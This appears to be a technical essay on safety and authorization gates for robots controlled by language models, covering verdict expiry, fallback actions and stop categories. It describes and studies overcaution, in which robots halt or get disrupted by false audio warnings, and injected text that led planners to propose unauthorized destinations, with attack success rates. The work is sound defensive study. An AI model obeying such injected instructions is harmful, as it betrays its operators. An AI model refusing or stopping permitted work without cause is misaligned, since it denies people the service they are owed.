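The speed of change in the scene determines how old is too old. Suppose "safe" means that no hand was within a distance d of the danger when the camera took the image, and that hands move no faster than a speed v. A hand then needs at least d/v to get there. If the dangerous part of the action lasts for a time D, the action has to start early enough to finish first:

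maximum verdict age = d/v − D

Zhu and colleagues give no hand speeds, so this example assumes 1 metre per second. A fast reach can exceed that, which would shorten the time each verdict stays valid. The arm is about to set down a hot mug, and the dangerous part, opening the gripper, takes 0.2 seconds. If the nearest hand was just over 60 centimetres away, the verdict stays valid for 0.4 seconds. At the speed measured in LEASH, Jev's answer would be out of date before it arrived. If nobody was within 3 metres, the verdict would stay valid for 2.8 seconds, and Jev would be fast enough.

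At the same speed, this is how far a hand can travel while the classifier is still working:

| Classifier | Time per verdict | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, early LEASH tests | 20 s | 20 m |
| GPT-6 Luna, LEASH supplement | 12 s | 12 m |
| Jev or Decisions API, as measured in LEASH | 1.5–2 s | 1.5–2 m |
| Decisions API, OpenAI's claim for some tasks | 0.10–0.18 s | 10–18 cm |

Few kitchens have 12 metres of clear space around the kettle.

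Other facts change more slowly. A phone will still be a phone throughout the task, so the judgement that it shouldn't go into water lasts that long. A cold pan on a burner may take a minute to become dangerous to touch. A verdict that depends on several facts is valid only until the first of them could have changed. A task gate's verdict may therefore last for minutes, while a commit gate's may last for less than a second.

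A gate could use a separate question for each fact and give each answer its own maximum age. Willison notes that Jev evaluates questions in parallel, so several questions should take about as long as one. Separate questions may also improve accuracy. Tech Trenches describes a test of a gate for computer commands in which splitting up the judgement reduced false positives from 14.5% to 1.8%. The test used only 130 commands and did not involve a robot.

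### The pause before a release or a pour

Suppose the planner proposes "carry the kettle to the mug and pour" as one action, and the carrying takes 15 seconds. With only an action gate, the verdict would be about 17 seconds old when the kettle tilted. LEASH's commit gate uses a fresh image, which reduces the verdict's age to about two seconds.

The fresh image would be much less useful if the arm didn't also pause. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels half a metre during a two-second review, so the verdict would be based on a position the kettle had already left. While the arm holds still, only the rest of the scene can change. The pause also comes while the kettle is still upright or the mug is still in the gripper, when waiting usually does little harm. A two-second wait is too long once the water is running or the mug is falling.

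The commit gate reviews a pour before it starts, but the danger may appear later. In one group of five RoboRisk tasks, which are almost the same as the kitchen arm's task, the robot pours a hot liquid and a person reaches towards the cup during the pour. The gate could correctly approve the pour because the hand isn't there yet. Zhu and colleagues describe no second review while the liquid is flowing, although the action gate would provide one if the planner divided the pour into several actions. They don't report separate results for these five tasks, so the paper doesn't show how often LEASH stopped a pour in time. They list monitoring during long actions as future work, along with dangers other than releasing and pouring.

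### Adding a time limit

LEASH's experiments tested permission limited to one action, not permission that expires after a set time. A designer could add a time limit as follows:

1. The gate records when the camera took the image, using the robot's own clock.
2. If the verdict is "safe", the gate adds the maximum age for that action to the recorded time, which gives the expiry time.
3. Just before the command goes to the motors, the harness checks the clock. If the permission has expired, the harness discards it and asks again with a new image.

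RLSOK, an open-source permission system for robots, has a similar final check, which its developer describes in the forum post *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?* RLSOK issues short-lived permits and, just before a command goes out, confirms that the software version, robot, configuration and approval still match what somebody authorized. To protect a hand near a kettle, it would also need to check the age of the image.

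If every verdict takes two seconds and expires after 0.4 seconds, the arm never receives a valid one, and the robot keeps requesting verdicts indefinitely. The designer can require more clear space around the arm or use a faster classifier. For detecting hands, a conventional sensor such as a light curtain is probably better, because it can react without waiting for a language model to interpret the scene.

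A pour lasts longer than a short permission, so the gate would have to renew permission while the water is running. Suppose the camera sends an image every P seconds, each verdict takes L seconds, and the arm needs S seconds to stop the flow. In the worst case, a hand comes within distance d just after the camera takes an image. The next image shows the hand P seconds later, the verdict arrives after another L seconds, and the flow stops S seconds after that. The hand stays safe only if

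P + L + S ≤ d/v.

With a clear distance of 1 metre, a hand speed of 1 metre per second and 0.3 seconds to stop the flow, a classifier that answers in 0.18 seconds leaves up to 0.52 seconds between images, so two images a second would be enough. If each verdict takes 1.5 seconds, the hand covers the metre before the verdict arrives, however often images are taken. According to UA.News, Nikunj Handa, who heads OpenAI's API, told TechCrunch that a delay of about 60 milliseconds could make it possible to analyse every frame of a video. The classifier would still have to recognize the hand for the flow to stop in time.

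If a renewal arrives late, permission expires while the kettle is still tilted. The harness then has to bring the kettle upright without relying on the expired permission.

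## Refusing the mission but allowing emergency actions in AuthGuard-R

If a robot loses permission to act while it is tilting a kettle, it needs another source of permission to set the kettle upright. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose a gate that refuses every ordinary action when one of its checks fails but keeps a few emergency actions available under a separate policy.

### A signed mission

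AuthGuard-R is conventional software, not a content classifier. It checks whether the operator authorized an action. A separate safety gate, where a content classifier would belong, checks whether the action is safe.

In the main example, an operator asks a hospital delivery robot to carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Software turns the request into a structured mission that specifies the robot, the package, the permitted places and tools, numerical limits such as maximum speed, and the expiry time. This mission permits the public corridor and the obstacle sensors, but not private offices or video recording. The operator reviews the mission and signs it with a cryptographic key.

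On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that names a different station. The planner treats the notice as a new instruction and plans a collision-free trip to Station 103. A safety gate would not block the trip, but even if the notice is accurate, it has no authority to change where the medicine goes. If Station 101 has closed, the operator can sign a new version of the mission to replace the old one.

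Software can verify a signature, unlike the unsupported claims of approval in the factory study. AuthGuard-R also labels each value with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the planner. Text from the camera can describe a corridor but can't change the destination.

### The checks, in order

When the planner proposes an action, software first converts it to a standard form with fields for the object, the places, the tool and so on. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the software rejects the action or asks for clarification. It must not guess, for example by replacing an unknown package with the nearest one. The gate then checks the following, in this order:

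1. The operator's certificate is valid.
2. The signature matches the mission. If someone changes "101" to "103" after the operator signs, this check fails.
3. The mission has the right format, and 14:30 hasn't passed.
4. The mission is still active. The gate looks this up in a registry of completed, revoked and expired missions.
5. The mission names this robot.
6. The action is within the mission. Its type, package, places, tools and numbers must all be permitted, any required conditions must hold, and protected fields must come from permitted sources.
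7. Enough people have approved it. The public corridor may need one approval, while a restricted area may need a supervisor's as well.

If any of the first six checks fails, the gate rejects the action. If the seventh fails, the gate requests the missing approval. Otherwise, it updates the mission's status, logs the decision and accepts the action.

An operator who revokes a mission stops the robot's next action, because the registry check runs before every action. IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft standard for software agents, is less strict. Revoking a task stops the agent from getting new permissions, but the agent may still be able to use those it already has until they expire. Even AuthGuard-R's published algorithm checks the time only before an action starts, so a long drive that begins at 14:29 can apparently continue past the deadline.

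### Why both gates must accept

The robot's controller carries out an ordinary action only if the authorization gate and the safety gate both accept it:

| Proposed action | Authorization gate | Safety gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive down the clear public corridor to Station 101 | Accepts | Accepts | The robot drives |
| Drive down a clear corridor to Station 103 | Rejects | Accepts | Blocked |
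| Drive to Station 101 while a patient is lying in the way | Accepts | Rejects | Blocked |
| Drive into a private office while someone is lying in the doorway | Rejects | Rejects | Blocked |

With either gate alone, the robot would carry out one of the two actions in the middle rows. The gates can run in either order. Chepuri and Srivastava put authorization first so that the robot doesn't run a safety check on an action it isn't allowed to take. This would save useful time if the safety gate waits two seconds for a classifier.

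The drawback is more false blocks. If one gate wrongly refuses 2% of good actions and the other 3%, and their errors are independent, the pair refuses 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%, of good actions.

If the classifier in the safety gate times out, the robot can't perform any ordinary action, even one the operator has clearly authorized. A stop command would also be blocked if it had to pass through the same two gates.

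### What stays available after a failure

AuthGuard-R's failure policy therefore separates progress on the mission from emergency safety. Invalid signatures, expired missions, missing fields, forbidden sources, stale state, registry errors and crashes in the policy checker all block ordinary actions. The gate reports a reason and may request clarification or a newly signed mission. Four emergency actions can stay available if the operator's organization has approved them in advance:

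- stop moving
- release dangerous force
- return to a marked safe position
- request human help

Chepuri and Srivastava say that emergency actions need a separate policy with narrow conditions, but they don't specify those conditions or say whether the safety gate must still accept each action. If the gate must accept them, a classifier outage disables all emergency actions. Otherwise, the narrow conditions are the only remaining check.

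The conditions may also depend on the part that has just failed:

| Failure | Effect on the delivery | Effect on the emergency actions |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's action doesn't name a package | The gate rejects the action | None |
| The time is 14:31 | The gate rejects every further step of the delivery | None, as long as the emergency policy has no link to the mission's expiry |
| The last position reading is too old | The gate rejects the next drive | The robot can't safely return, because it doesn't know where it is |
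| The policy checker crashes | The gate rejects everything | All four fail if the same checker evaluates their conditions |

A designer can avoid the last problem by putting the emergency policy in a separate program. AuthGuard-R's list of trusted parts includes an emergency controller, but the paper doesn't describe how it works.

### When an emergency action causes harm

A delivery robot that stops in a hospital corridor may block the way out. According to *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (Timmins, 2023), California's hospital-building regulator expects robots not to park in exit corridors or keep a fire door from closing completely. If a robot stops at a fire door that has already closed, it must leave a clear space at least as wide as the required corridor. A robot that loses permission halfway through a fire door should therefore clear the doorway before it stops, which takes a small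 movement that "stop" alone doesn't permit.

Emergency stops also need protection from misuse. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a type of attack that uses repeated false warnings to keep a robot from working. If the planner could trigger an emergency stop because of text it had read, an attacker could halt the robot without authorization. A trusted sensor or a person at a physical button should be able to stop the robot at any time, but text on a sign should not be able to.

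**Releasing force** could mean opening a gripper, reducing motor torque or releasing a brake, and AuthGuard-R's policy doesn't specify which. If the kitchen arm opens its gripper, it drops the kettle. Brakes on larger arms hold up the arm's weight, and Epson's *Precautions for Automatic Operation* warns that the arm falls while someone presses the brake-release switch. If the arm has trapped a person, a robot manual's *Emergency safety information* requires rescuers to make sure, before releasing the brakes, that the arm's weight won't press harder on that person. Hyundai Robotics' *Other Related Functions* tells them to take precautions first, such as using a rope or crane.

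Losing force by accident can have the same result. According to OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, a leaking hydraulic line can let an arm drop on a worker. A condition for automatic release therefore has to account for what the force is holding up as well as how strong it is. The manuals also rely on trained people who can look at the scene first, which a robot that has just lost its camera image can't do.

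**Returning to a safe position.** On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's software was designed to either stay still or pull over after a collision, depending on the type of collision. The software misclassified this one as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, puts the distance at about 20 feet (6 metres).

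The software already had conditions for pulling over, but it evaluated them using a wrong description of the collision. Cruise says its software update would have kept the car where it was. A condition for returning should therefore require positive evidence that nobody is touching the robot or underneath it. If the sensors can't establish that, the robot should treat the condition as unmet.

A robot's correct response to a fire alarm depends on where the fire is. Timmins expects a hospital to show how its robots will go to a holding room with smoke detection. But a robot must not open a fire door where a smoke detector has activated, or the holding room door if there is smoke inside. If the fire is in the robot's cart, the robot must stop, because returning would carry the fire through the building. The emergency policy needs information from the building's alarm system to distinguish these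 cases.

The marked position may also be occupied. UNC Hospitals (2018) describes emergency stopping areas for its TUG delivery robots and tells staff not to leave carts, chairs or stretchers in them. During a fire alarm, staff must also make sure the robots aren't blocking corridors or doorways.

A robot's call for help works only if somebody can answer it. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless cars handled more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the Saturday of the power cut. Waymo designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

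Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the event that creates the need for help can also cut off the call. A robot should request help only from a physical state that it can hold safely if nobody replies. (What that state should be for different tasks is a larger question than AuthGuard-R's list can settle.)

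### When the gate itself crashes

A fail-closed rule inside the gate has no effect if the gate has stopped running. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore require that a gate crash never let the planner's raw output reach the motors. Whether a robot meets this requirement depends on how engineers connect its programs.

In ROS 2, programs called nodes send messages to each other over named channels. Suppose the planner sends commands directly to the motor controller, and the gate monitors the same channel and cancels any command it rejects. If the gate crashes, every command goes through. This arrangement fails open, even if the gate's code rejects commands after every error.

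In the safer arrangement, the planner sends proposals only to the gate, and the motor controller accepts commands only from the gate. If the gate crashes, the controller receives no new commands. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest using SROS2, a set of security tools for ROS 2, to protect the nodes' identities and messages. With suitable permissions, SROS2 can block ordinary motion commands from every node except the gate, including commands sent over a direct link that an engineer added for testing and forgot to remove.

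The start-up configuration should require the gate, because otherwise somebody could start the robot without it and not notice. The configuration can keep the motors disabled until the gate signals that it is ready, and disable ordinary motion again if the gate exits.

Blocking new commands doesn't stop a movement already under way. A robot with permission to drive 20 metres may keep driving after the gate crashes, so the controller also needs a watchdog, a timer that the gate has to reset regularly. If the gate resets it every 0.1 seconds and the watchdog reacts after 0.3 seconds without a reset, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels up to 30 centimetres before it begins to respond. The watchdog then hands control to the emergency controller, which has to run separately from the gate.

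A regular signal proves only that some part of the gate is running, so the watchdog won't react if the policy checker freezes while another part keeps sending it. The gate could instead send the signal only after the checker correctly rejects a test action, such as a delivery under an expired mission.

If the gate restarts and restores an old copy of the registry, a completed mission may look active again. To prevent this, Chepuri and Srivastava recommend storage that survives a crash, a counter that can only increase, or a trusted record on another machine.

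### Results: 109 unauthorized actions, all rejected

The evaluation tested whether language models would propose unauthorized actions and whether AuthGuard-R would reject them. Two models acted as planners, and each trial included untrusted information intended to change the signed mission. The attacks followed fixed templates in half the trials, while in the rest another model revised each attempt after seeing the planner's reply.

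| Planner | Attack | Trials in which the planner followed the change | Resulting actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 |

The planners' behaviour varied a lot, which supports keeping authorization outside the planner. The gate rejected the planner's action in all 109 counted trials, but a trial counted only if the action changed a protected field of the mission, and the gate is designed to reject exactly those actions. The perfect rejection rate is good evidence that the comparison code works, but a correct program would almost certainly have achieved it. Neither planner ever tried to use a tool that the mission didn't permit, so the live trials didn't test that check.

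In a smaller test, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 unauthorized actions that were physically safe. The safety gate alone let all 11 through, as intended, and the two gates together blocked them all. The two gates also accepted all seven legitimate actions, but with so few, the false-block rate could still be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence.

The robot was supposed to return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the mission policy at first left out that condition, so the gate accepted a return that it should have refused. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and reran the recorded action, the gate rejected it. This is the most useful result for emergency actions because returning to a safe position is one of the four, and the error shows how easily a designer can omit a condition that makes such an action safe.

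### Untested parts and the limits of the proofs

Chepuri and Srivastava tested only the gates' decisions. They haven't yet connected AuthGuard-R to a full simulator, a ROS 2 control loop or a physical robot, and they report no tests of the emergency actions, a watchdog or a crashed gate. They recommend measuring the slowest 5% and 1% of decisions, because a rare long pause can disrupt a robot's control, but they publish no timings.

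One of the proofs for AuthGuard-R shows that every action the robot carries out is both authorized and safe, provided both gates are always right. The first action runs only if both gates accept it, and each later action runs only if both gates accept it in the state that the previous action produced.

The proof assumes that the safety gate judges correctly, which no content classifier in this field has achieved. It also assumes that attackers can't obtain the signing keys or alter the gate, and that the standard form of each action matches its physical effect. If an operator signs a mission with the wrong destination, the robot will deliver to the wrong place.

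The gates also depend on accurate information about the robot's surroundings. If the robot is in Room 103 but its software reports Room 101, the authorization gate can correctly approve "hand over the package" for Room 101, and the robot will hand it over in Room 103. A safety gate that uses the same position estimate would make the same error.

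## What the robot should do after its action is blocked

AuthGuard-R keeps a few pre-approved emergency actions available after a refusal, but the robot still needs a rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule is to replace every refused action with a command to do nothing.

### Replacing the action with zeros

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how that rule affects a simulated robot. Their system checks each action against fixed rules about speed and position before it reaches the motors. These rules are not a content classifier, but a refusal from either affects the robot the same way.

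Each action is a list of numbers, seven for one arm and twelve for two. If a movement is too fast, the software scales it down. If the robot's hand is within 8 centimetres of the edge of the workspace, the software removes only the outward part of the movement. But if the hand is in a keep-out zone, the software replaces the whole action with zeros, including any command to the gripper.

The zone was in the wrong place. It was set as a 10-centimetre square in the middle of the workspace, and the software added an 8-centimetre margin on every side. The resulting 26-centimetre square covered space that the arm had to cross to do its work.

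Qin and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each task with the checks and 50 without, and injected bursts of unsafe movements into both. The simulator counted violations of the workspace, the zone and a force limit:

| Task | Violations, without → with checks | Actions replaced by zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 → 0 | 100% |
| Place an object | 9,165 → 70 | 97.9% |
| Stack two objects | 10,072 → 0 | 99.8% |
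| Fit a nut onto a peg | 8,469 → 152 | 98.0% |
| Put three objects into bins | 8,847 → 0 | 100% |
| Insert a peg, using two arms | 6,099 → 3,973 | 75.1% |

On the five single-arm tasks, violations fell by 98.2% to 100%, but the software discarded almost every action, so the arm barely moved and completed no tasks with the checks on. On the two-arm task, violations fell by only 34.9%, because the checks tracked the position of only one arm.

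The completion figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Without the checks, the robot completed only the two-arm task, in one of 50 episodes, so the drop to zero could be chance. Four of the six tasks used untrained control policies that were unlikely to succeed anyway. The share of zeros is better evidence, because even a skilled policy can't do a task if the software discards nearly all its actions.

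The zone rule can also trap the hand. It checks only the hand's current position, so once the hand is inside the zone, the software discards even commands to leave. The kitchen arm has the same problem when its gate refuses "bring the kettle upright". The rule for the edge of the workspace is better in this respect because it still lets the arm move back towards the middle.

Qin and colleagues found a second fault in their released code. The software looked up the hand's position in a field that nothing had filled in, and used the default, which was the centre of the keep-out zone. It therefore blocked every action, wherever the arm was. (The results in the table come from a later test with real positions.) They suggest two checks that would have caught these faults:

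- Replay a movement that is known to be good, and confirm that the software lets it through.
- Confirm that the position the software receives matches the position the simulator reports.

Both would work for a gate with a content classifier. The gate's developers need to count completed tasks as well as prevented harms, because otherwise a gate that stops the robot permanently will get the best score.

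Replacing a blocked action with zeros doesn't always keep a robot arm still. If the numbers specify movements, the arm holds its position, but if they specify motor torques, an arm without brakes sags under its own weight.

### Softer motion when a proposal is late

Holding still can be harmful when a robot is pressing against something, because a stiff arm that has pushed a connector slightly out of line keeps pushing. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) describes a fallback for this kind of work. Vision-language-action models normally turn images and an instruction directly into movements, but the one in PaCo-VLA proposes only a target, the current stage of the task, and how the arm should respond to contact. A separate controller, which runs 250 times a second, determines the movement.

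The controller makes the arm behave like a weight attached to a spring and a damper. In one direction, the equation is

M × a + D × v + K × x = F

Here F is the measured force on the arm, x is the arm's distance from its reference position, v is its velocity and a is its acceleration. M is the inertia, D is the damping and K is the stiffness. The model can propose values for M, D and K.

If somebody pushes the arm with a steady force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, it comes to rest at x = F/K. That is 1 centimetre if the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and 10 centimetres if it is 100. Damping limits the speed to about F/D, which is 20 centimetres per second if D is 50 newton-seconds per metre and 2 centimetres per second if D is 500. With low stiffness and high damping, the arm therefore moves far but slowly when pushed.

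At each step, the controller chooses between the model's proposal û and a recovery rule R. Let g be 1 if the proposal contains usable numbers, is recent and fits the current task, and 0 otherwise. Let h be the state of a separate force monitor, and let H be the set of states in which that monitor calls for a hold, a retreat or a stop. The controller uses

- R(θ, z, h) if h is in H
- û if h is not in H and g = 1
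- R(θ, z) if h is not in H and g = 0

where θ stands for the last values of M, D and K, and z for the arm's current position, velocity and measured force. The recovery rule keeps or reduces the inertia, raises the damping, lowers the stiffness, and pauses the task at its current stage until a valid proposal arrives. A request to the model times out after 0.2 seconds, and a proposal expires after 0.3. LEASH's gates, at 1.5 to 2 seconds per verdict, would miss both limits every time.

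The controller also limits how much energy a change of settings can add. Raising the stiffness K of a spring while it is compressed by a distance x adds ½ × (increase in K) × x² of energy. For example, raising the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre at 1 centimetre of compression adds 0.04 joules. The controller subtracts this energy from a limited budget, which it refills as damping absorbs energy from the robot's motion. If the budget is too low, the controller makes only part of the change. Increases in inertia also use up the budget, but the recovery rule never increases inertia or stiffness, so the controller can apply the recovery settings in full even when the budget has run out. Any fallback should likewise work without the limited budget it might otherwise need, because a failure may have used it up.

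In simulation, the robot completed 141 of 144 tasks with a working model and stayed within its force and energy limits in all of them. When the model's information was out of date, the robot completed none but stayed within the limits in 142. With random proposals, it again completed none and exceeded a limit in 30 of 144 trials. The recovery rule applies only when a proposal fails the checks or the force monitor intervenes, and a random proposal can pass those checks. The energy budget doesn't prevent this kind of harm either because, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't cap peak force.

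On a physical arm, PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 of 30 for a conventional controller with an energy budget, and no trial crossed the force thresholds. Cao and colleagues don't report cutting off the model during these trials, so the evidence for the fallback comes from simulation.

The same fallback would be a poor choice for an arm carrying a kettle. A full kettle might weigh 15 newtons. If the controller treats that weight as an outside push, an arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre sags by 15 centimetres. Software can subtract a known weight, but a kettle gets lighter as it pours, so the correction would have to change with it.

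### Steering instead of refusing

Some machines have no safe way to do nothing. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, describes a simulated car that a language model steers past obstacles. The car travels at a constant 10 metres per second and can't brake. If an obstacle is 26 metres ahead, a guardrail that refuses to steer causes a crash 2.6 seconds later.

Their guardrail replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. It starts from a margin, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge and falls below zero in a crash. For each possible action a in situation z, it estimates

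Q(z, a) = the smallest margin that will ever occur if the car does a now and then steers as safely as possible.

If the proposed action's Q is above zero, the guardrail allows it. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. Suppose Q is −1 metre for going straight, 0.5 for steering left and 2 for steering right. If the planner proposes going straight, the guardrail steers right. If the planner proposes steering left, the guardrail allows it because left still avoids a crash, even though right is safer.

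A small language model learned these estimates by trial and error in the simulator. It reached the goal in 77.3% of drives and failed in 18.8%. A version that received exact positions instead of a text description reached the goal in 85.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, reached the goal in 39.5%, though newer models might do better.

Pandya and colleagues also compared the guardrail with a version of Llama Guard that they had retrained on driving and that could only respond by stopping. This version had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as it flagged a problem, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Drives with this version reached the goal no more often than drives with no guardrail. Evaluators of a robot's gate can make the same mistake if they end each trial at the refusal and record the result as safe.

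Adding a good steering policy to Llama Guard as a fallback barely helped, even though that policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of drives when it steered the whole way. The retrained Llama Guard predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by the time it blocked an action, steering often couldn't prevent the crash. The detector has to block the action early enough for the fallback to work. If the kitchen arm needs a second to bring the kettle upright, the detector has to block the pour at least a second before the mug overflows.

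The learned guardrail is still too unreliable to trust with boiling water. It recognized only 56% of the actions that its own steering would fail to recover from. It also needs accurate harm data from a simulator, and Pandya and colleagues tested it only in simulation. A kitchen arm has so few physical states that a designer can write and test a fixed fallback for each. The designer can still use the idea behind Q by checking, before each action, whether the fallback will still work afterward. The gate should permit the tilt only if the arm will be able to reverse it.

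### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers already have precise terms for stopping a machine. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the motor maker JVL reproduces from the European edition. The last column applies them to the kitchen arm in the middle of a pour:

| Category | Definition | Kettle in mid-pour |
|---|---|---|
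| 0 | Immediate removal of power from the motors | Jerks to a halt, still tilted |
| 1 | Controlled stop with power on, then removal of power | Halts smoothly, still tilted, and the arm can't correct it |
| 2 | Controlled stop with power left on | Halts smoothly, still tilted, but the arm can correct it |

In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as possible and the arm may leave its planned path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The company's robots make this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path as it slows down.

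The three stop categories describe how a machine comes to rest, but none of them stops the water. A pouring arm first has to make another movement, and only Category 2 leaves power available for it.

In ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, the inputs for emergency and protective stops trigger category 0 or category 1 stops, which remove power from the arm. If the classifier's timeout were connected to one of those inputs, a late verdict while the arm was pouring from a kettle would cut the power it needs to bring the kettle upright. A missing verdict should instead start the fallback action, after which the robot can hold its position with power on. The emergency button still needs its own connection.

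### A fallback for each state of the kitchen arm

The following table is a worked design for how the kitchen arm should respond when a verdict is missing. It isn't a standard, and nobody has tested it.

| State | Fallback action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Stay still and accept no new tasks | Waiting does no harm |
| Moving with an empty gripper | Slow to a stop along the current path, then hold position | A sudden change of direction could hit someone |
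| Carrying hot water | Slow gently and hold the kettle level; after 30 seconds, lower it onto the counter | A hard stop could spill the water, and the arm can't hold a full kettle through a long outage |
| Pouring | Reverse the tilt at a fixed speed, then follow the row above | Freezing would leave the water running |
| Touching a person | Stop pushing, let the person move the arm by hand, keep the gripper closed, and sound an alarm | Retreating could drag or trap the person, and opening the gripper could drop the kettle |

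The robot has to identify its own state without help from the classifier or the planner. Joint sensors can measure the tilt of the kettle, and force sensors can detect a load or contact. The camera is a poor choice for this, because a failed camera may be why the verdict is missing. Mistakes about the state can be serious, as in the Cruise accident.

A robot pouring water also needs to leave spare room in the mug, because water keeps flowing while the gate waits for a verdict and while the arm reverses the tilt. If water flows at 50 millilitres per second, the gate waits half a second, and reversing the tilt takes one second, up to 50 × 1.5 = 75 millilitres can still flow. The arm should therefore plan to fill a 300-millilitre mug with no more than 225 millilitres. If the gate waits two seconds, the mug needs 150 millilitres of spare room, so the arm should plan to fill it no more than halfway.

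The arm needs a clear place to put the kettle down. The gate can prepare for this by blocking the lift until the classifier has approved a landing spot. Somebody may put a plate there later, so the arm should lower the kettle slowly and stop if it meets resistance before the kettle should have reached the surface.

Two rows can apply at once, as when a person bumps the arm during a pour. The arm then has to give way to the person and also bring the kettle upright. PaCo-VLA suggests a way to do both, since its controller sets stiffness separately for three directions of movement and three of rotation. An arm could yield to sideways pushes while staying stiff vertically and resisting tilt. Cao and colleagues didn't test this combination, and a first test with a person pushing on a kettle of boiling water would risk scalding them.

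### False warnings that keep a robot stopped

If a robot always stops when something seems wrong, anyone who can fake a problem can keep it stopped. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested this on a simulated home robot. At each decision, a model received an image of a household scene, a task, the conversation so far, and a transcript of the robot's microphone audio. It then chose one of 25 actions. Steinberg and Gal added short false safety warnings to the transcript.

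The tests covered four models with seven system prompts. One prompt treated the audio as trustworthy, and the other six told the model in various ways to be more careful with it. This table covers the five most effective of the 15 warnings. "Disrupted" includes stopping, calling a person unnecessarily, and acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task.

| Instruction about audio warnings | Stopped, average of four models | Disrupted, lowest to highest model |
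|---|---|---|
| Trust them | 67.6% | 45–96% |
| Accept only a registered voice | 57.8% | 44–100% |
| Compare them with the camera image | 30.6% | 11–86% |
| Be cautious and ask the operator, but don't stop | 24.2% | 25–100% |
| Work through four checks first | 22.0% | 14–100% |
| Ignore them | 11.7% | 5–98% |
| Wait for three consistent signals in five seconds | 9.1% | 5–87% |

The last two prompts prevented most of the stops, but some models then disrupted the task in other ways. When Qwen3-VL was told to ignore audio, it stopped in 10% of trials but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept replying that it had noted the warning. It often did this without a false warning too, so Steinberg and Gal attribute only about 32 percentage points of the disruption to the warnings.

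When prompted to ignore audio, all four models also ignored real danger, responding to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. This is hard to avoid because a true warning and a false one can use exactly the same words, just as the same factory command was safe in some machine states and unsafe in others. The models in this study had no readings, such as motor temperature, to confirm or rule out a warning.

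Waiting for several signals has a different weakness, because anyone who can play one false warning can play three. In a separate test, two different false warnings stopped the models in 66% to 97% of trials, compared with 38% to 74% for one. The second warning seems to have counted as independent evidence, though both came through the same microphone. Software should count two warnings as agreement only if they come from separate sensors.

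The case for stopping by default depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as in CATWAY. If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as a false stop, the robot should stop whenever the chance that the warning is real is above about 1%. Each stop can then be the right decision even though most of them may be false alarms.

A good fallback strengthens this case because it makes a false stop less harmful. If the kitchen arm responds to a false warning by setting the kettle upright and waiting, the user loses a few minutes. If it freezes mid-pour, the false warning causes a scald. So improving the fallback is a better first response to false warnings than making the robot harder to stop.

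But the harm from repeated stops adds up. A hospital robot that never delivers its medicine can harm a patient, and if a home robot stops constantly, its owner learns to ignore its alarms. False warnings add to the interruptions that timeouts cause.

A reasonable compromise is to have any spoken warning trigger a short pause through the appropriate fallback, and to use readings from separate sensors to set how long it lasts. The pause protects a child whose parent has just shouted at the arm. If the force sensors and light curtain detect nothing and the classifier approves a new image, the arm can continue. After several unsupported warnings, it can alert its owner to a possible attack. A person would still need to check for hazards that none of those sensors can detect. Ordinary software should run these rules, because models prompted to give a graduated response were still disrupted in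 25% to 100% of trials. Steinberg and Gal also recommend checks outside the language model, but they haven't tested any.

### Who may restart the robot

A stopped robot looks safe, so people reach into its workspace. In one accident that OSHA describes, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot system was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the robot struck the worker.

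A robot can also start moving unexpectedly when its content classifier recovers from an outage. Suppose the server has been down for ten minutes, and the kitchen arm is holding an empty mug in the air. Its owner leans over to take the mug just as the server recovers. The gate receives "safe" for an image taken a second earlier, and the arm starts to move, even though every part of the software has worked correctly.

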